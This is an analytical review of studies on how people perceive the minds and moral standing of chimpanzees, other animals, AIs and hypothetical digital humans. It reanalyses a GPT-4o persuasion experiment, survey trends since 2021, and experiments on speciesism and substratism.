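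*The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) measures how people see machines they talk to. Its scores for how humanlike the machine's communication seemed were less stable over 12 weeks than over 4. Participants volunteered to answer again, and people who do so may be more careful than average.

Moral beliefs about animals seem at least as stable as beliefs about minds. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) introduced a six-question scale of speciesism, or giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Of the 677 people who completed the scale, 333 did so again four weeks later.

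| Questionnaire | Questions | Time between answers | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speciesism Scale | 6 | 4 weeks | 0.88 |
| Anthropomorphism questionnaire (IDAQ) | 15 | 1 week | 0.84 |
| Humanlike communication of machines | Several | 4 weeks | 0.80 |
| Humanlike communication of machines | Several | 12 weeks | 0.69 |
| Mind of a crocheted cactus, adults | 13 | About 15 days | 0.78 |
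| Mind of a crocheted cactus, children | 6 | About 14 days | 0.60 |

All of these figures are for totals or averages over several questions. No test–retest figure seems to exist for a single slider about how sentient or intelligent an animal or digital human is, or how bad it would be to harm one. A single question should be less stable than a scale, and running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives a rough estimate of how much less. If the six speciesism questions are equally reliable, one alone would have a reliability of 0.88 ÷ (6 − 5 × 0.88), or 0.55. The real figure could be higher, because the formula counts people's lasting views on a particular question, such as whether circuses may keep animals, as error.

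The assumed 0.70 for the sentience slider is therefore only plausible. Answers about chimpanzees probably change by fewer points than answers about digital humans, because chimpanzees are more familiar.

### Four rounds with GPT-4o

Allen and Caviola asked their participants the same questions twice to find out whether a conversation with an AI could change the answers. After the first ratings, they randomly assigned each person to discuss either chimpanzees or digital humans. Participants wrote the reasons for their harm rating of that being, then had four rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade them that harming the being would be as bad as harming a typical human. In each round, participants read a passage from the model and replied, and the researchers encouraged them to ask questions and object.

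Everyone then rated both beings again. The table shows each group's ratings of the being it had discussed, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Rating | Before | After | Change | p-value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, harm | 83.9 (21.6) | 87.6 (19.6) | +3.7 | < 0.001 | 0.36 |
| Chimpanzees, sentience | 87.3 (17.3) | 90.0 (16.5) | +2.7 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| Chimpanzees, intelligence | 57.2 (23.8) | 64.5 (25.4) | +7.3 | < 0.001 | 0.37 |
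| Digital humans, harm | 44.4 (36.1) | 56.9 (39.0) | +12.5 | < 0.001 | 0.59 |
| Digital humans, sentience | 53.7 (36.5) | 63.7 (37.1) | +10.0 | < 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Digital humans, intelligence | 76.6 (24.9) | 80.3 (25.6) | +3.7 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conversation had no effect. Cohen's d is the size of an effect in standard deviations. Allen and Caviola calculated both by comparing groups who had discussed different subjects. For digital humans, for instance, they compared the change among people who had discussed digital humans with the change among people who had discussed chimpanzees. The second group was a control because it also talked with the model and answered twice, but heard no argument about digital humans. The published table doesn't include the control groups' changes, so the 12.5 points is the whole rise in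 the harm rating, which may differ from the effect of the argument.

Participants answered the same questions twice, but this was not a test–retest study, because they could see their earlier ratings and were told to change them only if their view had changed. Someone who first answered 50, and would have answered 65 if asked afresh, had every reason to leave the 50 in place. The procedure therefore hid the ordinary variation in answers that a retest is supposed to measure, including most of the error from placing the handle.

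This was a sensible choice for measuring persuasion. If people had answered afresh with a reliability of 0.70, each person's change would have included about 28 points of noise. With 200 people in each group, the standard error would have been 2 points for each group's average change and about 2.8 points for the difference between the groups, enough to obscure the small changes for chimpanzees. But a correlation between the two sets of answers would not measure the slider's reliability, because it would reflect both persuasion and a strong hint to people to keep their earlier answers.

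Allen and Caviola take the result to suggest that people's beliefs about digital humans are highly malleable, but malleable beliefs can still be stable over time. A person could give the same rating every month for years because nobody argues with her about digital humans, and then change it after one conversation.

### Room to rise

The harm rating rose more than three times as much for digital humans as for chimpanzees, 12.5 points compared with 3.7. Allen and Caviola offer three possible reasons: people have thought less about digital humans, they have stronger doubts about whether such hypothetical beings would be sentient, and prejudice against digital beings may be easier to change than prejudice against other species. The difference may also be a ceiling effect, because the chimpanzee rating was already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

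A simple way to allow for the ceiling is to divide each rise by the distance that was left to 100. That is also the answer that the model was arguing for on the harm question. The harm rating of chimpanzees started 16.1 points below 100 and rose by 3.7, which is 23% of the distance. The harm rating of digital humans started 55.6 points below 100 and rose by 12.5, or 22%. The same calculation gives similar pairs for the other questions:

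| Rating | Chimpanzees | Digital humans |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 3.7 of 16.1 points (23%) | 12.5 of 55.6 points (22%) |
| Sentience | 2.7 of 12.7 points (21%) | 10.0 of 46.3 points (22%) |
| Intelligence | 7.3 of 42.8 points (17%) | 3.7 of 23.4 points (16%) |

The intelligence ratings are a useful check because chimpanzees, rather than digital humans, had more room to rise, and their rating rose by more points. All three pairs of ratings fit the explanation that the conversations were about equally persuasive for both beings and that the room left on the slider determined how many points each rating rose. If so, the experiment gives little reason to think that people are more open-minded about digital humans than about animals. The chimpanzee percentages are imprecise, though. If their sentience rating had risen by one point less or one point more, the share of the available room would have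 been 13% or 29%, respectively.

After people discussed digital humans, the standard deviation of their harm ratings grew from 36.1 to 39.0. If everyone had moved 22.5% of the way from their own rating to 100, it would have shrunk by 22.5%, to 28.0. This suggests that the average rose without everyone moving the same proportion of the way to 100.

If 22.5% of the people, spread evenly over the range of first answers, had changed their answers to 100 and the rest had kept theirs, the standard deviation would have been very close to the real one. The average square of the first answers was 36.1² + 44.4², or about 3,275. After the change it would be 0.775 × 3,275 + 0.225 × 10,000, or 4,788. Subtracting the square of the new mean, 56.9, leaves a variance of about 1,550 and a standard deviation of 39.4. For the harm rating of chimpanzees, the standard deviation would be 16.6 if everyone had moved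 and 20.1 if a few had changed their answers to 100. The actual figure was 19.6.

Real people won't have behaved quite so neatly, and other mixtures of large and small changes could produce the same figures. But the model seems to have changed the ratings of a minority a lot and those of most people little or not at all. The anonymised data would show whether this is right.

### What the researchers seemed to want

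Some participants may have changed their ratings so much because they were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, not because they had changed their minds. They could easily guess that answer after reading four passages in favour of one conclusion. Allen and Caviola acknowledge that such demand effects probably explain some or much of the result.

Their control group removes only part of the demand effect. It accounts for anything that would raise all ratings, such as a wish to seem kind after a conversation about morality. But people who discussed digital humans had a hint to raise their ratings of digital humans in particular, and people who discussed chimpanzees didn't, so the comparison between the groups still includes the effect of that hint. The comparison could also understate the effect of persuasion if arguments about chimpanzees made some people more sympathetic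 to digital humans too.

Participants' opinions of the conversation offer some evidence that it really changed their minds. On scales from 1 to 7, they gave the model an average of 6.43 for respect, 5.90 for understanding their views and 4.39 for raising points they hadn't considered. Those who gave higher marks also raised their harm ratings more, by about 3 to 4 extra points for each point on these scales. New arguments could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency to please, since it would lead people both to praise the researchers' chatbot and to raise their harm ratings.

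A better test would have the model argue the opposite to some participants, that harming a digital human is much less bad than harming a biological one. Demand would still affect the ratings by pushing them down, but a large difference between the two directions would be hard to attribute to demand alone. Researchers could also ask the questions again later, in a survey that appears unrelated to the conversation.

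Allen and Caviola planned to question the same people again after about a month, but they do not seem to have published any results from that follow-up. A harm rating for digital humans that stayed near 57 would be good evidence of a lasting change, though some people might remember what the researchers wanted. A return to 44 would be harder to interpret, because people might only have been polite the first time, or the arguments might have convinced them and the effect then faded.

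The follow-up could also have supplied the missing test–retest figure. People who had discussed chimpanzees heard no arguments about digital humans, so comparing their first ratings of digital humans with new ones a month later would be nearly an ordinary retest, provided that they couldn't see their old answers. If half of them returned, as in the study of speciesism, about 100 people would rate digital humans again. An observed reliability of 0.70 would have a margin of error from about 0.58 to 0.79, which is wide but much better than assuming a figure.

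A follow-up of that size would have been barely large enough to measure persuasion. With 100 people in each group and a reliability of 0.70, the standard error of the difference in average change between the groups would be about 4 points. A lasting effect of 12 points would be easy to detect, but one that had faded to 6 points might not be distinguishable from zero.

### The public's average since 2021

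Repeated surveys of different people can show whether the public's ratings as a whole have changed, but not whether each individual's ratings are stable. Suppose half the public rates AI at 20 and the other half at 70, and the two halves then swap ratings. The average is 45 both times, although everyone's answer changed. If everyone instead raised their rating by 10 points, the average would rise, but the correlation between first and second answers would be 1.

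The longest survey series about the minds of machines is Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) questioned 1,232 US adults for it in late 2021. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the robots and AIs of the time could experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational. The average of the four ratings is an index of mind perception. Pauketat and colleagues prefer such indices because many social scientists consider single questions less stable. They suspected that a single question was to blame when one of their own results, about social norms, was hard to interpret.

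*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) adds two waves from 2023, bringing the total to 3,500 people. The paper calls the study longitudinal, but it excluded earlier participants from later waves, so it tracks the population rather than individuals. Averaging the published means for the four questions gives 45.5 in 2021 and 48.6 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The published means have standard errors below 1 point, so the 3.1-point rise is probably not due to chance. Most other answers changed less clearly, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) report that only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 were statistically significant.

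In the latest wave with published results, from November and December 2024, the index was 45.6, almost the same as in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues warn against reading too much into these trends. The 5-point gap between their Prolific and panel samples is larger than any change between waves. If researchers had recruited the 2021 sample from general survey panels and the 2024 sample from Prolific, they might have reported that the public had become markedly more sceptical about AI minds.

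The index can also stay steady while its parts change in opposite directions, because two of its questions are about feelings and two are about reasoning. People could have come to see AI as cleverer but less capable of emotion without changing the average. The AI being rated also changed, since people in each wave rated the AI of their time. A person in 2024 might have used the same standards as in 2021 but given a different rating because AI systems had improved. Ratings of digital humans don't have this problem, because digital humans are still hypothetical and researchers can describe them in the same words every time. AIMS is the closest thing to a series on digital humans, as it includes a question about how much moral concern people should show for exact digital copies of human brains.

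*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results from them, so the published series ends two years ago, before much of the recent progress in AI. The series would also be more informative if the researchers invited some earlier participants back. They could then see how much of any change in the average came from people changing their minds, and how much individual answers move when the average stays the same.

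## How closely the ratings go with moral concern

People might care more about digital humans if they became convinced that digital humans can suffer. Averages for only two beings are weak evidence of this, so Allen and Caviola also checked whether individual participants who thought a being more capable of suffering also thought it worse to harm.

### What one more point of sentience goes with

Linear regression finds the combination of several quantities that best predicts another. Here it predicted harm ratings from people's sentience and intelligence ratings, adjusting for which being they were rating and whether they answered before or after talking with the AI model. Each extra point on the sentience rating went with 0.65 extra points on the harm rating, and each extra point on the intelligence rating went with 0.12.

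Suppose two people agree about how intelligent digital humans would be, but one sets the suffering slider to 40 and the other to 60. The regression predicts that the second person's harm rating will be 13 points higher (20 × 0.65). If they agreed about suffering but differed by 20 points on intelligence, the predicted difference would be only 2.4 points.

The regression fitted a single slope to both beings, so the being whose sentience ratings varied more had more influence on it. The variance of the first-round ratings was 1,332 (36.5²) for digital humans and 299 (17.3²) for chimpanzees. Digital humans supplied about four-fifths of the variation that determined the slope, so the true slope for chimpanzees could be quite different.

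The slope also doesn't show how somebody's moral concern would change if their beliefs about sentience or intelligence changed. In one experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, telling people that an imaginary AI was sentient raised its average sentience rating from about 6 to 69, but the effect on how people thought it should be treated wasn't statistically significant.

### Dividing up the harm gap

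Allen and Caviola conclude that people care little about digital humans mainly because they doubt that such beings could be sentient, rather than because of "pure substratism", which means giving a being less moral weight merely because it is digital. They add that more research is needed to separate the two explanations. The distinction matters because new evidence might change people's beliefs about sentience, while a prejudice against digital beings could be as hard to change as speciesism.

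Their published figures allow a rough test. If we multiply the difference between the two beings on each rating by the slope for that rating, we get the part of the harm gap that the rating accounts for:

| | Chimpanzees minus digital humans | Slope | Points of the harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | 87.3 − 53.7 = 33.6 | 0.65 | 21.8 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 − 76.6 = −19.4 | 0.12 | −2.3 |
| Both together | | | 19.5 |
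| Whole harm gap | 83.9 − 44.4 = 39.5 | | 39.5 |
| Left over | | | 20.0 |

The intelligence figure is negative because people rated digital humans as more intelligent, which should have made them care slightly more about digital humans. Together, the two ratings account for 49% of the gap. The regression implies that someone who thought the two beings were equally sentient and intelligent would still rate harming a digital human about 20 points lower. After the conversations, the ratings account for almost the same share, 15.2 points of a 30.7-point gap. On these figures, doubt about sentience explains much of the gap, but it would be too strong to say that the gap is mainly due to it.

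However, the slope of 0.65 is probably too low, because day-to-day errors in the sentience ratings flatten it. If their test–retest reliability is 0.70, the corrected slope is 0.65 ÷ 0.70, or 0.93. Sentience then accounts for 33.6 × 0.93, or 31.2 points, and subtracting 2.3 for intelligence leaves 28.9, which is 73% of the gap. The share depends heavily on the assumed reliability:

| Assumed reliability of sentience ratings | Corrected slope | Points explained | Share of the harm gap |
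|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no error) | 0.65 | 19.5 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 21.9 | 56% |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | 28.9 | 73% |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 37.4 | 95% |

The last row uses the reliability estimated earlier for a single question about speciesism, and at a reliability of 0.52 nothing would be left over. But if people's moods affected both their sentience and harm ratings, these shares are too high. So Allen and Caviola could well be right, but their regression doesn't establish it.

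### Substratism could be in either part

Any remaining difference may have causes other than substratism. A respondent might think that damage to a digital human could be undone by restoring a saved copy. She might also feel that harming a chimpanzee is especially bad because chimpanzees are rare, or because they can't understand what is happening to them. She would then rate the two harms differently without being prejudiced against digital beings.

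Substratism could also be hidden in the part that sentience explains, if people are reluctant to believe a being has feelings because it is digital. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, showed 201 people a picture of a woman working in a shop. They told half that she was human and half that she represented a near-future robot completely indistinguishable from humans. Participants rated her from 0 to 10 on consciousness, having a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The average was 7.01 for the human and 1.72 for the robot, and people who saw her as less of a living organism gave lower ratings.

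De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to a motive to put one's own species first. If they are right, some of the 33.6-point sentience gap in the 2024 survey comes from prejudice, and the regression treats that part as honest doubt. But participants may have believed that consciousness requires a living body. That belief could be wrong without being a prejudice, and sentience ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

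### A possible slip in the mediation results

Allen and Caviola also examined whether the conversations raised harm ratings by raising sentience ratings. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect goes together with a change in some intermediate quantity. This part, called the indirect effect, is here the conversation's effect on sentience ratings multiplied by the change in harm ratings per one-point change in sentience ratings.

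They report an indirect effect of 5.92 points for chimpanzees (95% confidence interval 3.40 to 8.50) and 0.60 for digital humans (0.04 to 1.25). Both intervals exclude zero, which supports their view that beliefs about sentience played a part. But the relative sizes of the effects seem reversed, because the conversations raised the sentience rating of digital humans by 10.0 points and that of chimpanzees by only 2.7.

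Dividing each indirect effect by the rise in sentience shows the problem. With the published labels, this gives 2.2 points of harm per point of sentience for chimpanzees (5.92 ÷ 2.7) and only 0.06 for digital humans (0.60 ÷ 10.0). The 5.92 is also larger than the whole 3.7-point rise in the harm rating of chimpanzees. Swapping the labels gives 0.22 for chimpanzees and 0.59 for digital humans, and the latter is close to the 0.65 from the regression.

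These divisions are rough because they leave out the changes in the comparison groups, so they suggest only that the labels may have been swapped by mistake. Anyone could check this by rerunning the analysis on the public data. If the labels were swapped, the change in sentience ratings accounts for a little under half of the 12.5-point rise in concern for digital humans. The rest could have come from the model's direct arguments about harm or from participants' wish to please.

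### Across beings, across people and within one person

"Concern goes with perceived sentience" can mean three different things. It can mean that the beings with higher average sentience ratings also have higher average harm ratings, or that the people who give higher sentience ratings also give higher harm ratings. It can also mean that each person cares more about the beings that she herself considers more sentient. One of these can be true while another is false, as in this invented example, where each cell gives a sentience rating and then a harm rating:

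| | Fish | Chicken | Dog | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 20, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 80 | 40, 60 |
| Eli | 30, 40 | 40, 40 | 80, 70 | 50, 50 |
| Faye | 70, 10 | 70, 20 | 70, 90 | 70, 40 |
| Animal's average | 40, 30 | 50, 40 | 70, 80 | |

In the bottom row, sentience and harm rise together from fish to chickens to dogs, with a correlation of 0.99. In the right-hand column, they move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.98, because Faye attributes the most feeling to animals but cares least about them overall. Dina's and Eli's ratings follow the same pattern as the averages in the bottom row. Faye thinks all three animals suffer equally but cares mostly about dogs, so her beliefs about suffering can't explain her preferences, and the bottom row alone doesn't show this.

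Real data show a similar contrast, though a milder one. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024), Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated a well-known 2012 study by Bastian and colleagues. In their first study, 959 American meat-eaters each rated 8 of 32 animals, ranging from houseflies to gorillas, on ten mental capacities, including pain, memory and planning. They also said how morally wrong it would be to eat each animal. The average ratings of mind and wrongness correlated at 0.83 across the 32 animals, but at only 0.24 across the 959 people.

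Squaring these correlations shows that ratings of mind explain 69% of the variance in objections to eating animals across animals, but only 6% across people. We can therefore predict fairly well whether Americans object to eating an animal from how much mind they attribute to it on average, but we can predict little about a particular American's objections from how much mind she attributes to animals. Even the 0.24 may be slightly too high, because someone asked about gorillas and dogs would give higher averages on both questions than someone asked about snails and prawns.

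Jacobs and colleagues suggest that averaging over many people minimises the influence of individual habits, such as a tendency to give high ratings. Averaging also removes most of the random error. The choice of animals matters too, since a list that runs from houseflies to gorillas includes very large differences in perceived mind. Jacobs and colleagues note that Possidónio's study, which used mostly mammals and birds, found no link between an animal's perceived mind and how edible people considered it.

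The distinction matters for the division of the harm gap. Allen and Caviola's regression allowed separately for which being people were rating, so the slope of 0.65 comes from disagreements about the same being. The harm gap is a difference between beings. The figures from Jacobs and colleagues show how misleading it can be to explain one with the other. To convert their correlations into slopes, we multiply each by the standard deviation of the concern ratings and divide by that of the mind ratings:

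- Across animals, 0.83 × 1.22 ÷ 0.76 gives 1.33 points of concern for each point of mind.
- Across people, 0.24 × 1.61 ÷ 1.00 gives 0.39 points.

The slope across people (0.39) is only 29% of the slope across animals (1.33), so using it to explain why concern differs between animals would leave out 71% of the difference that goes with perceived mind. We couldn't conclude that this 71% is due to prejudice, because the averages for the animals fit a line quite well. The slope across animals isn't a pure effect of perceived mind either, since people may attribute rich minds to the animals they already like. But the comparison does suggest that the unexplained half in the 2024 survey is weak evidence of substratism, because it might only mean that differences between people are a poor guide to differences between beings.

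### Animals that people care about more or less than expected

In *Man's best friends*, Higgs, Bipin and Cassaday (2020) found the same contrast in an online survey of 317 people, 70% of them women. Participants answered four questions about the mind of each of 12 animals and rated how far they agreed with killing that animal for medical research, basic science, food, pest control and other purposes, such as sport and fashion. Across the 12 animals, average mind ratings explained 79% of the variation in agreement. Across people, mind ratings explained only 9.5 percentage points more of the variation than characteristics such as gender and diet did alone. Women objected more than men to killing each animal, although the two groups' mind ratings didn't differ significantly.

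Even with such a strong pattern across animals, some of them don't fit it:

| | Belief in mind (1 to 7) | Agreement with killing it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6.27 | 2.29 |
| Dog | 6.12 | 2.24 |
| Dolphin | 6.11 | 2.18 |
| Pig | 5.44 | 2.86 |
| Parrot | 5.29 | 2.45 |
| Rabbit | 5.09 | 2.72 |
| Rat | 5.04 | 2.98 |

Participants attributed the most mind to chimpanzees but objected more to killing dolphins and dogs. The differences are tiny, and the one between dogs and chimpanzees could be due to chance, though Higgs and colleagues treat this as a key finding. The comparisons in the lower rows of the table are more convincing. Participants rated rabbits and rats almost equally for mind, yet were clearly more willing to have rats killed. They were also more willing to have pigs killed than parrots, even though they rated their minds about equally. When the question was only about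 food, belief in mind explained just 51% of the variation, and people accepted eating pigs, chickens and fish more readily than their ratings of these animals' minds would predict.

The animals' reputations may explain some of these exceptions. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) asked 146 people in Britain, half of them vegetarians or vegans, to each rate the mind and moral standing of five popular animals, such as rabbits and butterflies, and five unpopular ones, such as rats and wasps. After allowing for some people giving higher ratings in general, each extra point of mind (on a scale from 5 to 35) went with 0.44 extra points of moral standing (on a scale from 4 to 28).

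With perceived mind held constant, meat-eaters gave popular animals 4.48 points more moral concern than unpopular ones, the same difference associated with about 10 extra points of perceived mind (4.48 ÷ 0.44). For vegetarians and vegans, the difference was 1.72 points. Errors in the mind ratings could inflate both figures, for the same reason they inflate the leftover part of the harm gap, but they are unlikely to explain why the difference was so much larger among meat-eaters.

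### Valuing a being less despite believing that it suffers as much

One comparison avoids the problem of errors almost entirely, because people's beliefs and their choices pointed in opposite directions. In the fourth of their studies of speciesism, Caviola and colleagues asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, and then donated $100 in proportion to the answers. One charity helped severely mentally disabled humans and the other helped chimpanzees. For each, the description said that $10 would spare one individual a day of pain and suffering. Participants also rated both groups from 0 to 100, in what the researchers presented as a biology quiz to encourage accurate answers:

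| | Severely mentally disabled humans | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 54.1 | 66.8 |
| Capacity to suffer | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Share of donation points | 72.5 | 27.5 |

Participants rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than the disabled people and at least as capable of suffering, yet they gave the disabled people more than two and a half times as many points. Random errors can't explain why the average choice went against both average beliefs, so something besides perceived suffering and intelligence must have influenced the choice. It could have been species membership itself, or related considerations such as sympathy for the disabled people's families.

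People's scores on the speciesism scale helped predict how they divided the points, even after the analysis accounted for beliefs about suffering and intelligence and for traits such as empathic concern. Adding the scores explained another 7% of the variation in the comparison between disabled humans and chimpanzees, where beliefs had already added 17%. The scores also added 7% in a comparison between dogs and pigs, and 17% in one between humans and animals in general. In a fifth study, 99 students chose whether to spend time giving feedback to a charity for homeless people or to one seeking legal rights for chimpanzees. Each extra point on the seven-point speciesism scale multiplied the odds of choosing the human charity by about 3.4, while the two beliefs made almost no difference.

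This is good evidence that some people value animals less for reasons other than doubts about their minds. It's plausible that some would also value digital beings less for such reasons, but existing AIs don't show an obvious penalty for being artificial. Ladak and colleagues found that perceived experience predicted how much people think AIs matter morally, and its effect was more than twice that of perceived agency. Yet people gave every AI more moral standing than one might expect from its rated experience. The robot puppy Jennie averaged 16.9 out of 100 for experience and 35.9 for moral patiency, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner averaged 4.9 and 18.4.

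People may have reasons to object to harming things they don't think can feel. Even a rock scored 11.7 for moral patiency. Caviola reports that many participants who were reluctant to harm an AI said that doing so was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. Consistent with this, the 2024 regression predicts a harm rating of about 9.5 (44.4 − 0.65 × 53.7) for someone who thought digital humans couldn't suffer at all but gave them an average intelligence rating. So a low harm rating above zero isn't evidence that the respondent secretly thinks the being can suffer.

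The same line predicts a harm rating of only 74.5 for someone at the other end of the slider, who thought digital humans could suffer as much as people do. Correcting the slope for a reliability of 0.70 raises the prediction to 87.4. The public data could show what such respondents actually answered. Researchers could also subtract each person's first-round rating of digital humans from their rating of chimpanzees, for both sentience and harm, and look at the people who saw no difference in sentience. If these people also saw little difference in harm, substratism would probably be weak. If they still rated harm to digital humans 20 points lower, something other than perceived sentience would have to explain the gap. Some of them would have given equal sentience ratings only by chance, so a second set of ratings a few weeks later would make the test much more convincing.

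## Whether perceived minds cause moral concern

Suppose a man who eats bacon thinks that pigs feel very little. This belief may be why he is willing to eat bacon, or he may hold it because he wants to keep eating bacon. Or pigs may seem very unlike people to him, which lowers both his estimate of their feelings and his sympathy for them. He would give pigs low sentience and harm ratings in all three cases, so a correlation between the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

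The explanations lead to different predictions about digital humans. If belief in a mind creates concern, good evidence that a simulation can suffer should make people care about it. If self-interest shapes the belief, people will resist that evidence once digital humans are doing useful work for them. If likeness to humans drives both the belief and the concern, a humanlike face might make people care more than any evidence would. All three explanations could be partly true, and experiments can estimate each effect separately.

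### Telling people that an AI can feel

The most direct test is to change what people believe about a being's feelings and see whether their concern changes. Pauketat and colleagues did this in their second experiment, in which 256 Americans each read one of two lists of facts about Corion, their imaginary AI assistant. In one list, Corion had moods and emotions, and a cool breeze made it happy for the rest of the day, while in the other it could not sense or feel anything. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

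The description of feelings raised Corion's average sentience rating by 63 points out of 100 (d = 2.91) but raised moral concern by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on questions about how people should treat robots and AIs was 0.24 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on questions about whether fairness applies to them was 0.26. Two later experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, found clearer effects on the treatment questions. From their test statistics, we calculate d values of 0.41 (2 × √(30.91 ÷ 737)) and 0.28 (2 × √(27.98 ÷ 1,447)).

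Believing that an AI has feelings seems to cause some moral concern, though far less than one might expect from such a large change in belief. Part of the reason may be that the concern questions were about robots and AIs in general. A participant who became convinced that Corion was unhappy could still think that other robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, deserve no respect. Asking how bad it would be to harm Corion might have revealed a much larger effect.

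Autonomy mattered as well as feelings. In the first experiment, participants who read that Corion could switch itself on and choose its own goals showed more concern for AIs than those who read that it couldn't (d = 0.44 for treatment and 0.33 for fairness). They also rated Corion's sentience about 30 points higher, so they may have cared more because they inferred that it had feelings. In the largest experiment, which varied autonomy and sentience independently, concern was lowest when Corion had neither, and not clearly higher when it had both than when it had only one. This pattern looks more like a threshold, where any sign of a mind is enough, than a steady rise in concern with perceived feeling.

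### Chimpanzees with the same minds as humans

Experiments on moral concern for animals have mostly varied intelligence and related abilities while holding the capacity to suffer constant. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reported six studies with 2,217 participants on why people put humans before animals. In the first, 250 Americans read about scientists studying how chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans solve puzzles. Individuals with "lower mental capacity" weren't self-aware and couldn't plan, while those with "higher mental capacity" had some language, could make simple plans and had a basic sense of right and wrong. Participants read that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all could suffer equally.

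Participants then imagined that two individuals had a lethal disease and that they could save only one. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the chimpanzee), where 4 meant that saving either would be equally right:

| Human's capacity | Chimpanzee's capacity | Favoured human | Equally right | Favoured chimpanzee | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% | 1.72 |
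| Higher | Higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% | 2.05 |
| Lower | Lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% | 2.08 |
| Lower | Higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% | 2.65 |

Giving the chimpanzee a higher capacity moved the mean towards the chimpanzee by 0.33 points if the human also had a higher capacity (d = 0.33) and by 0.57 points if the human had a lower one. But when their capacities were equal, the mean was more than 1.9 points on the human side of the midpoint. The effect of being human was therefore roughly three to six times as large as the effect of the difference in capacity.

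That ratio depends on how large a difference the researchers described. In a second study, 253 people also considered enhanced chimpanzees with minds at or above the level of a typical human. When the human and the chimpanzee were equally capable, 70.0% favoured the human (d = 1.07, measured from the midpoint). When the chimpanzee was more capable, 53.3% still favoured the human and 28.9% favoured the chimpanzee.

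Mental capacity also affected people's choices between two individuals of the same species. In the first study, 48.0% favoured saving a more capable chimpanzee over a less capable one (d = 0.82), and 32.4% did the same for humans (d = 0.63). Almost everyone else thought saving either would be equally right. This is good evidence that perceived mental capacity causes some moral concern, and that people apply this standard more readily to animals than to humans.

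The study is weaker evidence about sentience. Because all the individuals could suffer equally, it can't show what would have happened if participants had thought the chimpanzees suffered less. The levels of capacity also differed in more than intelligence, since individuals with lower capacity couldn't feel grief or guilt.

Some participants also didn't accept the description. The researchers excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities at least 5 points below those of matching humans, though including them didn't change the pattern. The remaining preference for humans may not be pure speciesism, because participants could have been considering how many years each individual had left to live.

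### Similar beliefs and different choices

Children seem to agree with adults about animals' minds but not about how much animals matter. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults how smart humans, dogs and pigs are, how much pain they can feel, and how sad and scared they can be. The two age groups gave similar ratings. But when asked to save either a human or a dog from a sinking boat, 85% of adults and only 35% of children chose the human. Of the children, 28% chose the dog and the rest couldn't decide.

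Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, then set the animals' abilities themselves. They told children aged six to ten and adults about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys really smart and others less smart. All of them could feel emotions and pain equally. Participants again chose whom to save from sinking boats. The researchers coded saving the person as −1, saving the monkey as 1 and being unable to decide as 0, which gave these averages:

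| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really smart person or really smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Really smart person or "super smart" monkey | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

In the first two rows, which compare equals, adults favoured the person much more than children did. The effect sizes were 0.74 and 0.84 in the US sample of 122, and 0.55 and 0.43 in the Spanish sample of 185. Something other than beliefs about minds must therefore affect these choices and change as people grow up. Wilks and colleagues suggest that adolescents absorb a social norm that humans are special. Children may also prefer to treat everyone alike. Survey method may have contributed to the US difference too, since the American adults answered online while researchers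 questioned the children directly.

Both age groups were more willing to save a "super smart" monkey, described as smarter than any person, than a monkey described as being as smart as the person. Intelligence influenced concern here too, but the two age groups still made different decisions after reading the same description.

### A lamb on its way to slaughter

To test whether self-interest shapes beliefs about minds, researchers have to change the motive and measure the belief. Bastian and colleagues did this in their 2012 study of meat-eaters, and Jacobs and colleagues repeated the experiment with 959 Americans. Each participant saw pictures of a cow and a lamb. The captions said that one would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass with its companions, while the other would go to an abattoir and its meat would be sold in supermarkets. Participants rated each animal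 from 1 to 7 on 15 capacities, including pain, joy and planning.

Participants rated the animal on its way to slaughter 4.66 on average, compared with 4.81 for the grazing one. The finding replicated, although the effect was smaller than in the original (d = 0.30, compared with 0.40 among 66 people). The researchers didn't try to repeat the third original study.

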